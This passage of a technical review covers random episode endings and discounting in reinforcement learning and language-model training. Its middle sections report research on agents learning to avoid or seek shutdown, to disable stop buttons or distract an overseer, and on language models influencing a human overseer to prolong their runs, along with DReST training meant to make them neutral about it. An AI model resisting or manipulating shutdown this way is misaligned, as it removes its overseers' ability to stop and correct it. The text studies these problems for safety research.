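| Endless episode with γ = 0.95, 0.5 subtracted | 10 | −4 |

In the endless episode, both policies lose 10 units, so their ranking stays the same. With random endings, each policy loses 0.5 units for every step its episode lasts, so the careful policy loses five times as much as the careless one and becomes the worse choice.

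Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied this effect in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), using AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. They treated death as a state that the agent can never leave and where its reward is always 0. If its other rewards are all positive, the agent tries to stay alive, and if they are all negative, it seeks its own death. Shifting the scale of the rewards can therefore switch the agent from one behaviour to the other. They also proved that the agent becomes more confident of its survival over time, much as the robot in the coin-toss example lowers its estimate of the risk.

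Some researchers have proposed using this deliberately, by giving an agent the goal of being shut down and making useful work the way to achieve it. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that an agent that prefers short episodes might behave badly on purpose to get people to shut it down.

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a related theorem that doesn't depend on a reward function. As Thorstad describes it, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about what follows but not about the tampering itself. The agent will then reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after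 a press.

Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't include a request to shut down. Such a request is evidence that carrying on could do harm. Suppose carrying on is worth 20 units to the parcel robot, but after a request it believes there is also a 5% chance of damage that it values at −500 units. Carrying on is then worth −5 units, so the robot should stop. An agent that cares about human wishes also has a direct reason to comply. For example, Thorstad's dog drops disgusting things it finds on the pavement when told to, even though it would rather eat them. Both replies apply only to an agent that cares about harm or about what people want. The request would give a robot that values only sorted parcels no reason to stop, unless the damage also reduced the number of parcels it could sort.

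### Emergency stops that teach avoidance

An emergency stop makes an episode's ending depend on the agent's behaviour, because a supervisor presses it when something goes wrong. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied how simulated agents learn from such stops. In one environment, Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft. The agents started with a policy that imperfectly imitated a skilled pilot. In the standard version, a simulated expert stopped the run whenever the agent's action was much worse than the best one available.

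In one test, Pronovost and colleagues attached no reward or penalty to the stops. The only remaining terms in the training objective came from the starting policy, so the agent should have kept flying as before. But the learning algorithm treated each stop as a termination and counted no reward after it. The agent learned to avoid the stops, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers explain that the loss of later rewards outweighed everything else in the objective. The learned value of continuing was presumably positive. If it had been negative, the same training should have taught the agent to seek the stops.

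The remedy was to treat a stop as truncation, in which the run still ends but the learner adds its own estimate of later reward. With e = 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, the learner's target for a stopped step changes from −e to −e + γV(s′). A stop then reduces the agent's reward by exactly the penalty that the designer has chosen, and by nothing if there is no penalty. (Since the learner still counts the rewards after a stop, the stop no longer discounts those rewards either.)

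Pronovost and colleagues also tested stops that came at random, regardless of what the agent was doing, each with a penalty of 1. With truncation, these stops had surprisingly little effect until they became very frequent. The agent landed successfully in 99% of test runs after training without random stops, in 92% when the stops were frequent enough to interrupt four out of five runs of normal length, and in 61% when they were frequent enough to interrupt 99% of such runs. A penalty that is equally likely after every action gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the fall to missing data, because an agent whose runs keep stopping early seldom practises the end of the landing.

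An agent penalized for stops can still learn to avoid them in a way that is useless for the task. In another test, the supervisor intervened only when the craft descended too quickly near the ground. Agents trained only to avoid the stops learned to stay away from the ground, so they never landed, and their reward did not reflect this failure. Agents whose objective also kept them close to their starting policy learned to land.

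### Learning from an observer who can end the episode

Sometimes a designer wants an agent to learn from endings because they show what people dislike. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, give the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who ends the ride after too much discomfort. In their model, each action has a cost that the agent can't see. If the costs so far add up to C, the chance that the episode ends at the current step is

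1 / (1 + e^(b−C)),

where b represents the observer's patience. With b = 3, for example, the chance is 4.7% per step if the agent has made no mistakes, 11.9% after mistakes with a total cost of 1, and 50% after a total cost of 3. If there were no further costs, the ride would last another 21, 8 or 2 steps on average. At 1 unit of reward per step, a single mistake with a cost of 1 therefore lowers the value of the rest of the ride from 21 units to 8. Costs can also be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

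If every cost is zero, the chance of ending is constant and the model reduces to ordinary discounting with γ = 1 − 1/(1 + e^b). (The paper gives 1/(1 + e^b) as the discount factor, but by its definitions that is the chance of ending.) If any cost is nonzero, the agent must track C, because the value of a moment on the road also depends on how much discomfort the passenger has already put up with.

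The agent learns the costs from whether the episode continues after each step. If it does, that suggests the costs so far are low. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated cost of an action in a given state shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there. Their practical method, TermPG, trains three neural networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate. It then discounts later rewards by the estimated probability that the episode will last until they arrive, so the discount factor varies with the agent's behaviour.

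The researchers tested the method in a driving game in which the agent changed lanes and earned reward for overtaking. In one version, a simulated passenger secretly disliked the coins on the road. In another, five people marked the points in recorded drives where they would have ended the ride, and a model that imitated them acted as the passenger. The researchers also used simple versions of Atari games with hidden costs. The table gives the average reward over five training runs in four of the six tests.

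| Method | Coins | Human passengers | Space Invaders | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Standard training with a fixed penalty for endings | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.5 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 8.2 |
| TermPG without the variable discount | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |

TermPG did best in all four, though with human passengers its lead over a fixed penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the variable discount lowered the reward every time, and in Breakout it eliminated TermPG's entire advantage. The agent evidently learned more when its value estimates reflected its own effect on the ending.

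Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward are compatible aims, because an agent that lasts longer can collect more reward. That is reassuring if the agent can last longer only by pleasing the passenger, as in a game where it could only change lanes. An agent that could distract the passenger or disable the stop button would have the same incentive to do those things. TermPG would also learn that such actions have low or negative costs, like good driving, because it can observe only that the ride continues.

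### How ordinary training rewards longer episodes

An agent can learn to postpone the end without a model of the observer. Policy gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, repeatedly adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected return. Ribera Borrell and colleagues worked out the correct formulas for episodes whose length depends on the policy. They begin by splitting the expected return into two factors:

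expected return = (average episode length) × (average reward per step)

The second average pools the steps of many episodes, so longer episodes get more weight. Making episodes 10% longer therefore raises a positive return as much as earning 10% more per step.

To find the direction of improvement, the method takes each step of each episode and multiplies the policy change that would make the chosen action more likely by Q(s,a), the expected return from that action onwards. The formula needs no separate term for episode length. If later rewards are positive, an action that postpones the end has a higher Q, so training makes that action more likely. A robot that happens to repair its cable during training would gradually learn to do so regularly, even if its designer never thought about the cable.

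The average length also appears as a factor in front of one version of the formula. Textbooks often drop it, reasoning that it only changes the size of each adjustment. Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the average length changes as the policy improves. If it grows from 20 steps to 100, adjustments made without the factor become five times smaller relative to the correct ones. The direction is still right, but learning slows down. In most of their experiments, the correct formulas led to faster convergence.

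### Training an agent to be neutral about length

A designer can try to make the agent indifferent to when the episode ends, instead of making the ending harder to influence. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good 10-step run to a bad 10-step run, but has no preference between a 10-step run and a 100-step run. They count an agent as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as having no preference if it chooses at random.

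The method uses a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, which Thornley and colleagues had tested earlier on very simple agents. Suppose an agent moves around a small grid and shuts down after two steps. In that time it can reach a coin worth 2. If it first presses a button that delays shutdown by one step, it can reach a coin worth 4 instead. The agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row and can't remember what it did in earlier rounds. In round i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

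λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

The fraction c/m removes the advantage of the longer run, because it equals 1 whether the agent collects the coin worth 4 in a long run or the coin worth 2 in a short run. The other factor makes a run length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. With λ = 0.9, an agent that presses the button in the first two rounds gets 0.9 for a third long run but 1.11 for a short one.

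Over 32 rounds, an agent that always presses the button earns about 15.9, while one that presses it at random half the time earns about 32.7 on average. Alternating would earn slightly more, 32.9, but an agent without a memory can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward chooses all available lengths with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each length.

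DReST works very differently from a random ending, despite the word "discounted" in its name. A random ending lowers the value of every later reward, but the agent still benefits from postponing the end if it can. DReST removes that benefit without penalising investments that yield reward before the end. A neutral agent may even invest more than one that maximises expected return.

A neutral agent is supposed to act as if it had no influence over how long it will run. In the formal version of neutrality, the agent adds up the value of an option over all possible episode lengths without weighting them by their probabilities. Suppose a parcel robot's episodes last either 10 or 100 steps, and building a tool leaves it 20 units worse off in the short episodes and 70 better off in the long ones. If 95% of episodes are short, the tool loses 15.5 units on average, but a neutral robot that values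 these units equally at both lengths would still build it. Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent from copying itself or hiring help if that improves its results at every length.

### Results with trained agents

Cullen and colleagues first trained small neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality by how evenly the agent spread its choices over the available episode lengths. An agent that always chose the same length would score 0. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0, and agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75 with one learning algorithm and 0.77 with another.

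Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the episode length it had chosen. DReST agents scored 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinary agents. But the ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so they suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the grids.

It is harder to tell whether this neutrality carries over when an agent can spend resources to influence its own shutdown. In an early test, small language models could gain more expected reward by influencing a human overseer. A model with ordinary training influenced the overseer in 91% of 100 prompts, and a model trained with DReST did so in 47%.

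The team later trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. They then tested the models on 500 prompts with a new structure, in which influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at every length. Suppose a model that leaves shutdown alone has an equal chance of a short run worth 10 points and a long run worth 50, for an average of 30. If it interferes, it has a 90% chance of a long run, but the scores fall to 8 and 45. The average rises to about 41, so an ordinary maximiser would interfere. A neutral agent would not, because the score is lower at both lengths.

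| | Before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B: share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 53% | 0% |

The training prompts contained no uncertainty about length, so the models had learned something more general than the choices they were trained on. But they still put a 23% to 30% probability on giving something up to influence shutdown, which a fully neutral agent would never do. A model that always took its most likely choice would almost never interfere, but one that sampled from its probabilities, as deployed language models often do, would interfere in about a quarter of cases.

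On control prompts, Qwen tended to influence shutdown when this improved the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when it didn't change those scores, as the theory predicts. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score at every length. It may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown, which is safer in some ways but isn't neutrality.

### What neutrality gives up

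Thorstad argues that this kind of training makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent has two steps to collect coins and can get three more steps by pressing a button. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many more coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares this to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you will have more money if you don't pay. That argument fails because it ignores how not paying affects your chance of going to jail, and a neutral agent similarly ignores how its actions affect the length of its run.

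In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, a neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an ordinary one collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 400, the averages would be 201 and 400. Thorstad is right that the value lost has no upper limit. But the loss as a share of the best result is limited, because an agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability gets at least half of what the better length offers. With ten equally likely lengths, it might get only a tenth.

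Cullen and colleagues had acknowledged the problem before Thorstad's paper appeared. They agree that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs, and they regard that preference as the source of resistance to shutdown. The loss of coins is therefore partly intended. Thorstad replies that whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations, and that existing arguments haven't shown such resistance to be likely.

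They also reply that the grids overstate the practical loss. In a grid, the agent can decide for certain how long it will run, so having no preference means choosing a length at random. In the real world, it can usually only change the probabilities of different lengths. A neutral agent would then do its work as well as it could, as if its chance of being shut down at each moment were fixed. It would lose performance only where it ought to use resources to stay in operation, and people who want it to continue can leave it switched on.

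The answer also depends on what counts as shutdown. If a flat battery counted, a neutral parcel robot would not give up any parcels to recharge, and it would soon stop working. If the robot instead stands idle with a flat battery until someone switches it off, recharging doesn't change the length of the run but lets the robot sort more parcels in that time, so a neutral robot would recharge. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense, and their usefulness score can't show whether they are, because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

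## How is a random time limit built into training, and when does it really discount?

A random time limit takes only a few lines of code, but it discounts later rewards only if the learning algorithm assigns no value to anything after the cut-off and the agent can't tell when the cut-off will come. The usual advice on handling time limits was written for other purposes and tends to violate one of these conditions, so a designer who follows it can lose the discount without noticing.

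### Choosing the chance of ending and drawing the length

The designer starts from the slowest investment that training should still reward. An investment's payback time is the episode length at which its gains equal what the agent gave up. If the agent gives up c units, spends d steps building and then gains b extra units per step, the payback time is d + c/b steps. The parcel robot's tool therefore has a payback time of 10 + 20/1 = 30 steps.

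If N is the longest payback time the designer wants to allow, p = 1/N is a safe choice. An investment that pays back within N steps at least breaks even in an episode of exactly N steps. Replacing that fixed length with a constant chance of ending at each step, with the same average length, cannot lower the expected benefit, because the benefit is a convex function of length. At p = 1/30, for example, the robot gains about 1.4 units from the tool.

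With this choice, every investment that pays back fast enough is still worthwhile, but so are some slower ones. At p = 1/30, a project that takes 50 steps to build and gives up only as much as it later earns in five steps is still worth starting, although its payback time is 55 steps. To discourage a particular investment, the designer needs a p above that investment's break-even point, which is 3.5% for the tool. The examples below use 5%.

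The training program can test for an ending after every step, by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and stopping if it is below p. Or it can draw the whole length in advance. It picks one random number U between 0 and 1 and sets

L = ln U / ln(1−p), rounded up.

L is greater than t exactly when U is less than (1−p)^t, so the survival probability is (1−p)^t, as required. With p = 0.05, U = 0.5 gives an episode of 14 steps and U = 0.05 gives one of 59. Drawing the lengths in advance lets the designer run two versions of an agent on the same set of lengths, which makes comparisons less noisy. The advantage of testing at every step is that the agent has no preset length to discover.

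If there is such a number, the program has to keep it out of the agent's input. Some leaks are easy to miss. A simulator might place fewer parcels on the line when the episode will be short, or a language model's prompt might include the number of tool calls left. A count of the steps so far is harmless if p is constant, because it gives no information about the time left.

For a language model, the designer must also decide what a step is. A 5% chance of ending after each turn does not penalize long reasoning within a turn, while a chance of ending after each token does. The per-token chance has to be far smaller. For episodes to average 4,000 tokens, p must be 0.025%.

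The score is the undiscounted sum of the rewards up to the ending. Most programs also need a maximum length, so that one very long episode doesn't hold up the training run. If each step has a probability p = 0.05 of ending the episode and the maximum is 100 steps, only 0.6% of episodes reach the maximum. When an episode is cut off at the maximum, the learner can add its estimate of later reward, as long as it adds nothing at the random endings. The weights on later steps then keep shrinking geometrically beyond step 100.

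### What the learner counts after the cut-off

After every step, many learners move their value estimate for the current state towards a target, which is the reward just received plus their estimate for the next state. Using an estimate in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet is called bootstrapping. Whether a random ending discounts depends on whether the learner still bootstraps at the cut-off.

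Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases. Write r for the reward, s′ for the next state and v̂ for the learner's estimate. If the time limit is part of the task, the target is

r at every ending, and r + γv̂(s′) otherwise.

(In this case they also give the learner the remaining time as an input.) If the limit is only a convenience during training, and the agent should behave as if the task went on, the target is

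r at endings that belong to the task, and r + γv̂(s′) otherwise, including at the time limit.

Now suppose the limit is random. Under the first rule, the target is r with probability p and r + γv̂(s′) with probability 1 − p, so on average it is r + γ(1−p)v̂(s′). The chance of continuing, 1 − p, multiplies the value of the future just as a discount factor would. Under the second rule, the target is r + γv̂(s′) whether or not the episode stops, so p does not affect it.

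For an agent with γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance of ending, the two rules have these consequences:

| Target at a random ending | Combined factor per step | Effective horizon | Net payoff of the robot's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| r (termination) | 0.9405 | 17 steps | −11 |
| r + γv̂(s′) (truncation) | 0.99 | 100 steps | +70 |

The second rule fails when γ = 1 and the task has no natural end, because a steady positive reward then has infinite value and the learner's estimates keep growing. A designer who bootstraps at random endings therefore still needs an explicit discount factor in such a task.

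Pardo and colleagues tested the second rule on their small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 units. Episodes still lasted at most three steps, but the agent now headed for the goal worth 50 from every square, even when it could not get there before the cut-off. The limit no longer affected how far ahead the agent looked. The method is meant to achieve this, so that designers can train agents on short runs for tasks that last much longer. Pardo and colleagues recommend it for any interruption that does not come from the task itself, and a designer could easily put a random time limit in that category.

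Software can encourage the mistake. Epic Games' *ELearningAgentsCompletion*, a page of documentation for a toolkit that trains characters in video games, lists two ways for an episode to end. With "truncation", the critic (the part of the learner that estimates values) supplies the rest of the return, and with "termination" the learner expects zero reward from then on. A random time limit sounds like the former, but it needs the latter label in order to discount. (The emergency stops in Lunar Lander needed the opposite correction.)

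Some learners don't bootstrap. They wait until a run ends and use the rewards it produced, so a run that stops early scores less, and a random ending discounts without special handling. Several methods for training language models work this way. GRPO, one of the most common, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Random endings change that spread, so their effect matches a discount factor only approximately.

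A constant chance of ending has a practical advantage over a hidden fixed limit for learners that store and reuse past steps. Under a fixed limit, how often an episode ends in a given state depends on the agent's behavior at the time, so old records become misleading as the agent improves. In another grid, with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues found that learning deteriorated quickly as the store of old steps grew, unless the learner bootstrapped at the limit. Under a constant p, every step has the same chance of ending the episode whatever the agent does, so old records don't become misleading for this reason.

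### If the agent knows its limit

When a time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues advise telling the agent how much time is left. In standard simulated control tasks, this made learning more stable and often raised the final score. With γ = 1, agents without this information often failed badly, because the same state was worth a lot early in an episode and little near the end, and they could not tell which case they were in.

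When an episode has the same chance of ending at every step, the expected time left is always the same, so a state has one correct value whenever the agent visits it. The agent can learn well without knowing its time limit, and telling it the limit would change what it learns.

With p = 0.05, the parcel robot never builds its tool if the episode length is hidden. If it knows the length, it builds the tool in episodes longer than 30 steps, which are 21% of the total. These episodes last 50 steps on average, so the robot is building the tool or already has it for 54% of all the steps it runs.

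Rewards at step 60 are equally rare whether or not the robot knows its time limit. But a robot that doesn't know its limit has to choose one policy for all episode lengths, rather than a separate policy for each.

Even a vague hint can make building the tool worthwhile. If the robot learned only that an episode would last more than 20 steps, it could expect 40 steps in total and 30 with the tool, so building would gain it 10 units on average. Telling a language model in its instructions that it has plenty of time may have a similar effect.

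### Random endings compared with an explicit discount factor

Instead of ending episodes at random, a designer could run every episode to a fixed length and discount rewards by a factor of γ = 0.95 per step. This would give the same expected values but different training data.

If 1,000 training episodes each have a 5% chance of ending at each step, they contain about 20,000 steps in total. If every episode instead ran for 100 steps, they would contain 100,000, so the random endings cut computation by four fifths. The steps left out are later ones, with only about 46 episodes still running at step 60 and 6 at step 100.

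The agent therefore learns what to do at step 60 from few examples. This hardly affects its training score, because the steps from 60 onwards carry less than 5% of the total weight, but it could matter a great deal if the agent later works for longer. Pardo and colleagues suggest varying the starting state to address a similar problem with short training runs. With random endings, some episodes can likewise begin in situations that usually arise late, such as a warehouse with full bins. If p is constant, nothing else needs adjusting, because the expected time left is the same from any starting point.

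Random endings also add noise. If nothing else in the task is random, a single discounted episode shows that building the tool loses 8 units. With random endings, the result ranges from a loss of 20 to a large gain, with a standard deviation of 18. The learner needs about 20 episodes, or roughly 400 steps, before the average loss is twice its standard error. The single long episode takes 100 steps, so the saving in computation from random endings can disappear when the learner has to judge a rare or close decision.

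An explicit discount has the advantage of leaving the agent no ending to postpone, but it can still change how long the agent works. If one attempt at a task succeeds after 8 turns and another after 16, and the only reward is 1 at the end, then with γ = 0.95 the first turn of the shorter attempt gets a credit of 0.95^7, or 0.70, and the first turn of the longer one gets 0.46. With a 5% chance of ending after each turn instead, 0.70 and 0.46 would be the probabilities of finishing. An extra turn therefore lowers the average return equally in both cases, but the discount does this by reducing the credit for every success, while random termination does it by making more attempts fail.

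Ma and colleagues measured the effect of explicit discounting in the app-based tasks where it had reduced completion rates. They examined groups of training attempts at the same task in which every attempt succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups, depending on model size. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the share fell to between 5% and 16%. Models trained with the discount learned to make shorter attempts than GRPO-trained models, by 9% at 4 billion parameters and 20% at 9 billion. Without the discount, their attempts were about as long as those of GRPO-trained models.

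Ma and colleagues also tried favouring brevity only where every attempt succeeded. This made almost no difference to the completion rate in the smallest model, but in the two larger ones the rate fell from 78.2% to 73.6% and from 78.7% to 74.3%. One possible explanation is that the models learned to finish quickly on tasks they could already do, then carried that habit over to tasks that needed more turns.

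### Random token budgets in AnytimeReasoner

The most developed use of random limits with language models is AnytimeReasoner, a training method introduced in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to produce a model that can give a good answer whenever its reasoning is interrupted, rather than to discourage investment. A busy online service could then cut some requests short.

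The model first writes out its reasoning, which the paper calls thinking, and then a short summary with the final answer. A budget b limits the number of thinking tokens. If the thinking is longer than b, the program keeps only the first b tokens, adds an ellipsis and a marker that closes the thinking, and makes the model answer from what is there. Training maximises

J = E[P₁r(z, b₁) + P₂r(z, b₂) + … + P_m r(z, b_m)],

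where z is the full thinking, P_j is the probability of budget b_j, and r(z, b_j) is the average score of the answers the model gives after the first b_j tokens. In the main experiments, the budgets were 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, and an answer scored 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise.

For discounting, this is a termination, although the paper describes it as truncating the thinking. The learner counts only the answer the model gives at the cut-off and adds no estimate of what the model would have worked out with more tokens.

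The budget probabilities determine the implied discount. If a line of reasoning contains the right answer from some point on, its expected score is the probability that the budget reaches that point. Qi and colleagues compared three distributions: "base", which always allows 8,000 tokens; "linear", which makes each budget's probability proportional to its size; and "uniform". The table compares the weights these distributions give an answer with those from a constant 25% chance of ending after every 2,000 tokens, up to the same maximum.

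| Smallest budget that allows a correct answer | Base | Linear | Uniform | Constant 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The linear and uniform distributions do discount late answers, but not at a constant rate. Under the uniform distribution, the chance that the current budget is the last rises from 25% to 33%, then 50%, and finally 100%. A model that has already used 6,000 tokens therefore has less reason to begin a slow line of reasoning than one that has just started.

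These weights can reverse the choice between two strategies. Suppose a quick method solves 60% of problems within 2,000 tokens and gains nothing from more, while a careful one solves 80% but needs all 8,000. The careful method is better under the base distribution, but under the uniform one it scores only 0.2, against 0.6 for the quick method. It scores higher than the quick method only if the largest budget has a probability above 75%.

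This setup is the hidden case, with a known maximum. The model does not receive its budget as an input, and it could not detect the budget from the text, because the program generates the full thinking, up to 8,000 tokens, before cutting it at the four points. Over many questions, the model can still learn the distribution of budgets, and it may have some sense of how much it has already written.

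AnytimeReasoner scores every line of reasoning at all four budgets instead of drawing one at random. This removes the noise that random lengths would add, but it saves no computation on short episodes. Training took less than 10% longer than with GRPO. The extra scores also help identify which part of the reasoning mattered. If the answer is wrong at 4,000 tokens and right at 6,000, the tokens in between probably contributed.

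Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. The table gives its average accuracy on five sets of test problems, first with the full budget of 8,000 tokens and then averaged over 32 budgets spaced 250 tokens apart.

| Training | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over all budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
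| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, base | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, linear | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, uniform | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The uniform version beat GRPO by 3 percentage points on average over all budgets. The base version, which always trained the thinking for the full 8,000 tokens, already beat GRPO by 1.9 points because of other changes, including separate training in how to answer from unfinished reasoning. Varying the budgets added the other 1.1 points on average but lowered accuracy by 0.2 points at the full budget. This moved some accuracy towards small budgets, as a discount should, but the effect was modest. The results also give little sign that the model gave up slow strategies it needed.

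In a separate experiment on reasoning length, Qi and colleagues added the linear budgets to GRPO and left the rest of the method almost unchanged. The model's reasoning became clearly shorter, even when it could use all 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy improved. Two versions of GRPO with an explicit length penalty also shortened the reasoning, but they lost accuracy and trained less stably. One of these reduced the reward for a correct answer by up to 20%, with larger reductions for longer reasoning. Random budgets reward the model only for finding the answer sooner, and don't penalize tokens it writes afterward as long as the answer stays correct.

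The paper also proves that the score averaged over budgets can't exceed the score with full-length thinking, so raising the average raises a lower bound on the full-length score. The bound can be far below that score, as in the example above, where the careful method averages 0.2 over the budgets and scores 0.8 with the full budget. The proof assumes that the model summarises its reasoning perfectly, so that more thinking never hurts on average.

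Untrained summaries can violate that assumption. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*, cut off the reasoning of seven models at fixed points to see how quickly their answers improved. On one set of competition maths problems, the open model GPT-oss-120B scored 32.0% at the largest budget but averaged 43.9% over all budgets. Putting examples of good and bad partial reasoning in the prompt raised an overall measure of early answer quality by 1 to 11 points. Zhang and colleagues did not train the models under these cut-offs, so the cut-offs could not teach the models to discount anything.

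### Budgets that adapt to the model

A fixed distribution of budgets treats easy and hard problems alike. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, let the distribution change during training. They sort problems by difficulty and track ρ, the share of each group that the model currently solves. The average budget for a group is then

(initial average) × (1 − 0.6ρ) + 0.3 × (1 − ρ) × 4,096 tokens.

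When the starting budget is 1,500 tokens, a group with a 90% success rate gets about 800 tokens on average, and a group with a 20% success rate gets about 2,300. The program draws each budget from a bell curve around its group's average.

Unlike in AnytimeReasoner, the model here receives its budget as an extra signal at every layer of the network. It can then plan for that budget, like a robot that is given L, and reason briefly when the budget is small and longer when it is large. A limit given in advance doesn't teach the model to discount an uncertain future.

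Hiding the number would only partly solve this, because hard problems get larger budgets, and a model that recognises a hard problem can guess it has more time. The budget also depends on how well the model did earlier in training, so its behaviour can affect later limits, though not the limit of the episode it is in.

Rahman and colleagues compared the two methods on a model with 7 billion parameters. With 512 tokens, accuracy on a large set of competition problems was 52.7%, against 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner. With 4,096 tokens, it was 71.8% against 70.1%. The paper's headline gain of 8.3 points is less reliable because it amounts to two more correct answers on a test of 24 problems.

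The adaptive distribution contributed little. With 1,024 tokens, AnytimeReasoner solved 58.2% of problems. A version that was given its budget and trained to think and answer as a single process solved 59.8%, and adding the adaptive distribution raised this to 60.4%. Because that version made both changes at once, its 1.6-point gain can't be attributed to the disclosed budget alone.

### Random endings in games with several players

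Research on groups of agents offers a different reason to make endings random. When two agents interact repeatedly, one can make an instrumental investment by giving up a reward now so that the other will cooperate later. If both know which step is the last, giving up a reward at that step earns nothing. And if neither will cooperate at the last step whatever happens, they have less reason to give up a reward just before it.

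Test suites for such agents use both fixed and random endings. Melting Pot is a collection of small games that tests how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original version, in which episodes lasted 1,000 steps unless a game's description gave another length. Its successor, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), includes Coins, a game with a random ending.

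In Coins, two players collect coins, and each player has their own colour. A player gains 1 unit for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 units. An episode lasts at least 300 steps, and after that it has a small chance of ending every 100 steps. The paper prints this chance as 0.05%, which would make the average episode more than 200,000 steps long. The intended figure is probably 5%, which gives an average of about 2,300 steps.

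Some partners in Coins retaliate. One type responds to a single wrongly taken coin by grabbing coins of both colours for the next 100 steps. A player that knew the last step could take its partner's coins just before the end and escape most of the punishment. With a random ending, it can't tell when that would be safe, which is probably why the episode length is random. Agapiou and colleagues describe a similar end effect in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if others remain nearby. An agent on its own has no reason to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode.

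Other games in the suite have fixed lengths, even where early investment matters. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players share a field of 348 berry plants for 2,000 steps. If they replant the whole field in one colour, each unripe berry is three times as likely to ripen at each step as it was in the original mix of three colours. Agapiou and colleagues describe this replanting as an investment that pays off for the rest of the episode.

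In both games, the explicit discount factor probably had more influence than the form of the ending. Agapiou and colleagues trained all their agents with γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, a twentieth of an episode of Allelopathic Harvest. In Coins, a 5% chance of ending every 100 steps is only about 0.05% per step, which shortens that horizon to about 95 steps. The random ending can therefore keep agents from knowing which step is last, but it adds very little discounting. That uncertainty was not enough to produce cooperation, since none of the algorithms they tested learned to cooperate in Coins.

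## Do trained models respond to the chance of ending, and does the habit last when it changes?

Some language models change their behaviour when a prompt states the chance that an episode will end, while others barely react. Researchers have mostly tested this in games where the only investment is cooperation with another player. There is less evidence on whether a short-sighted habit survives once the random endings stop. Habits from training seem to carry over to longer runs, but the experiments so far can't distinguish short-sightedness from a lack of practice.

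### Cooperation as an investment

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. But when the same two players meet repeatedly, cooperating now can keep the other player cooperating later.

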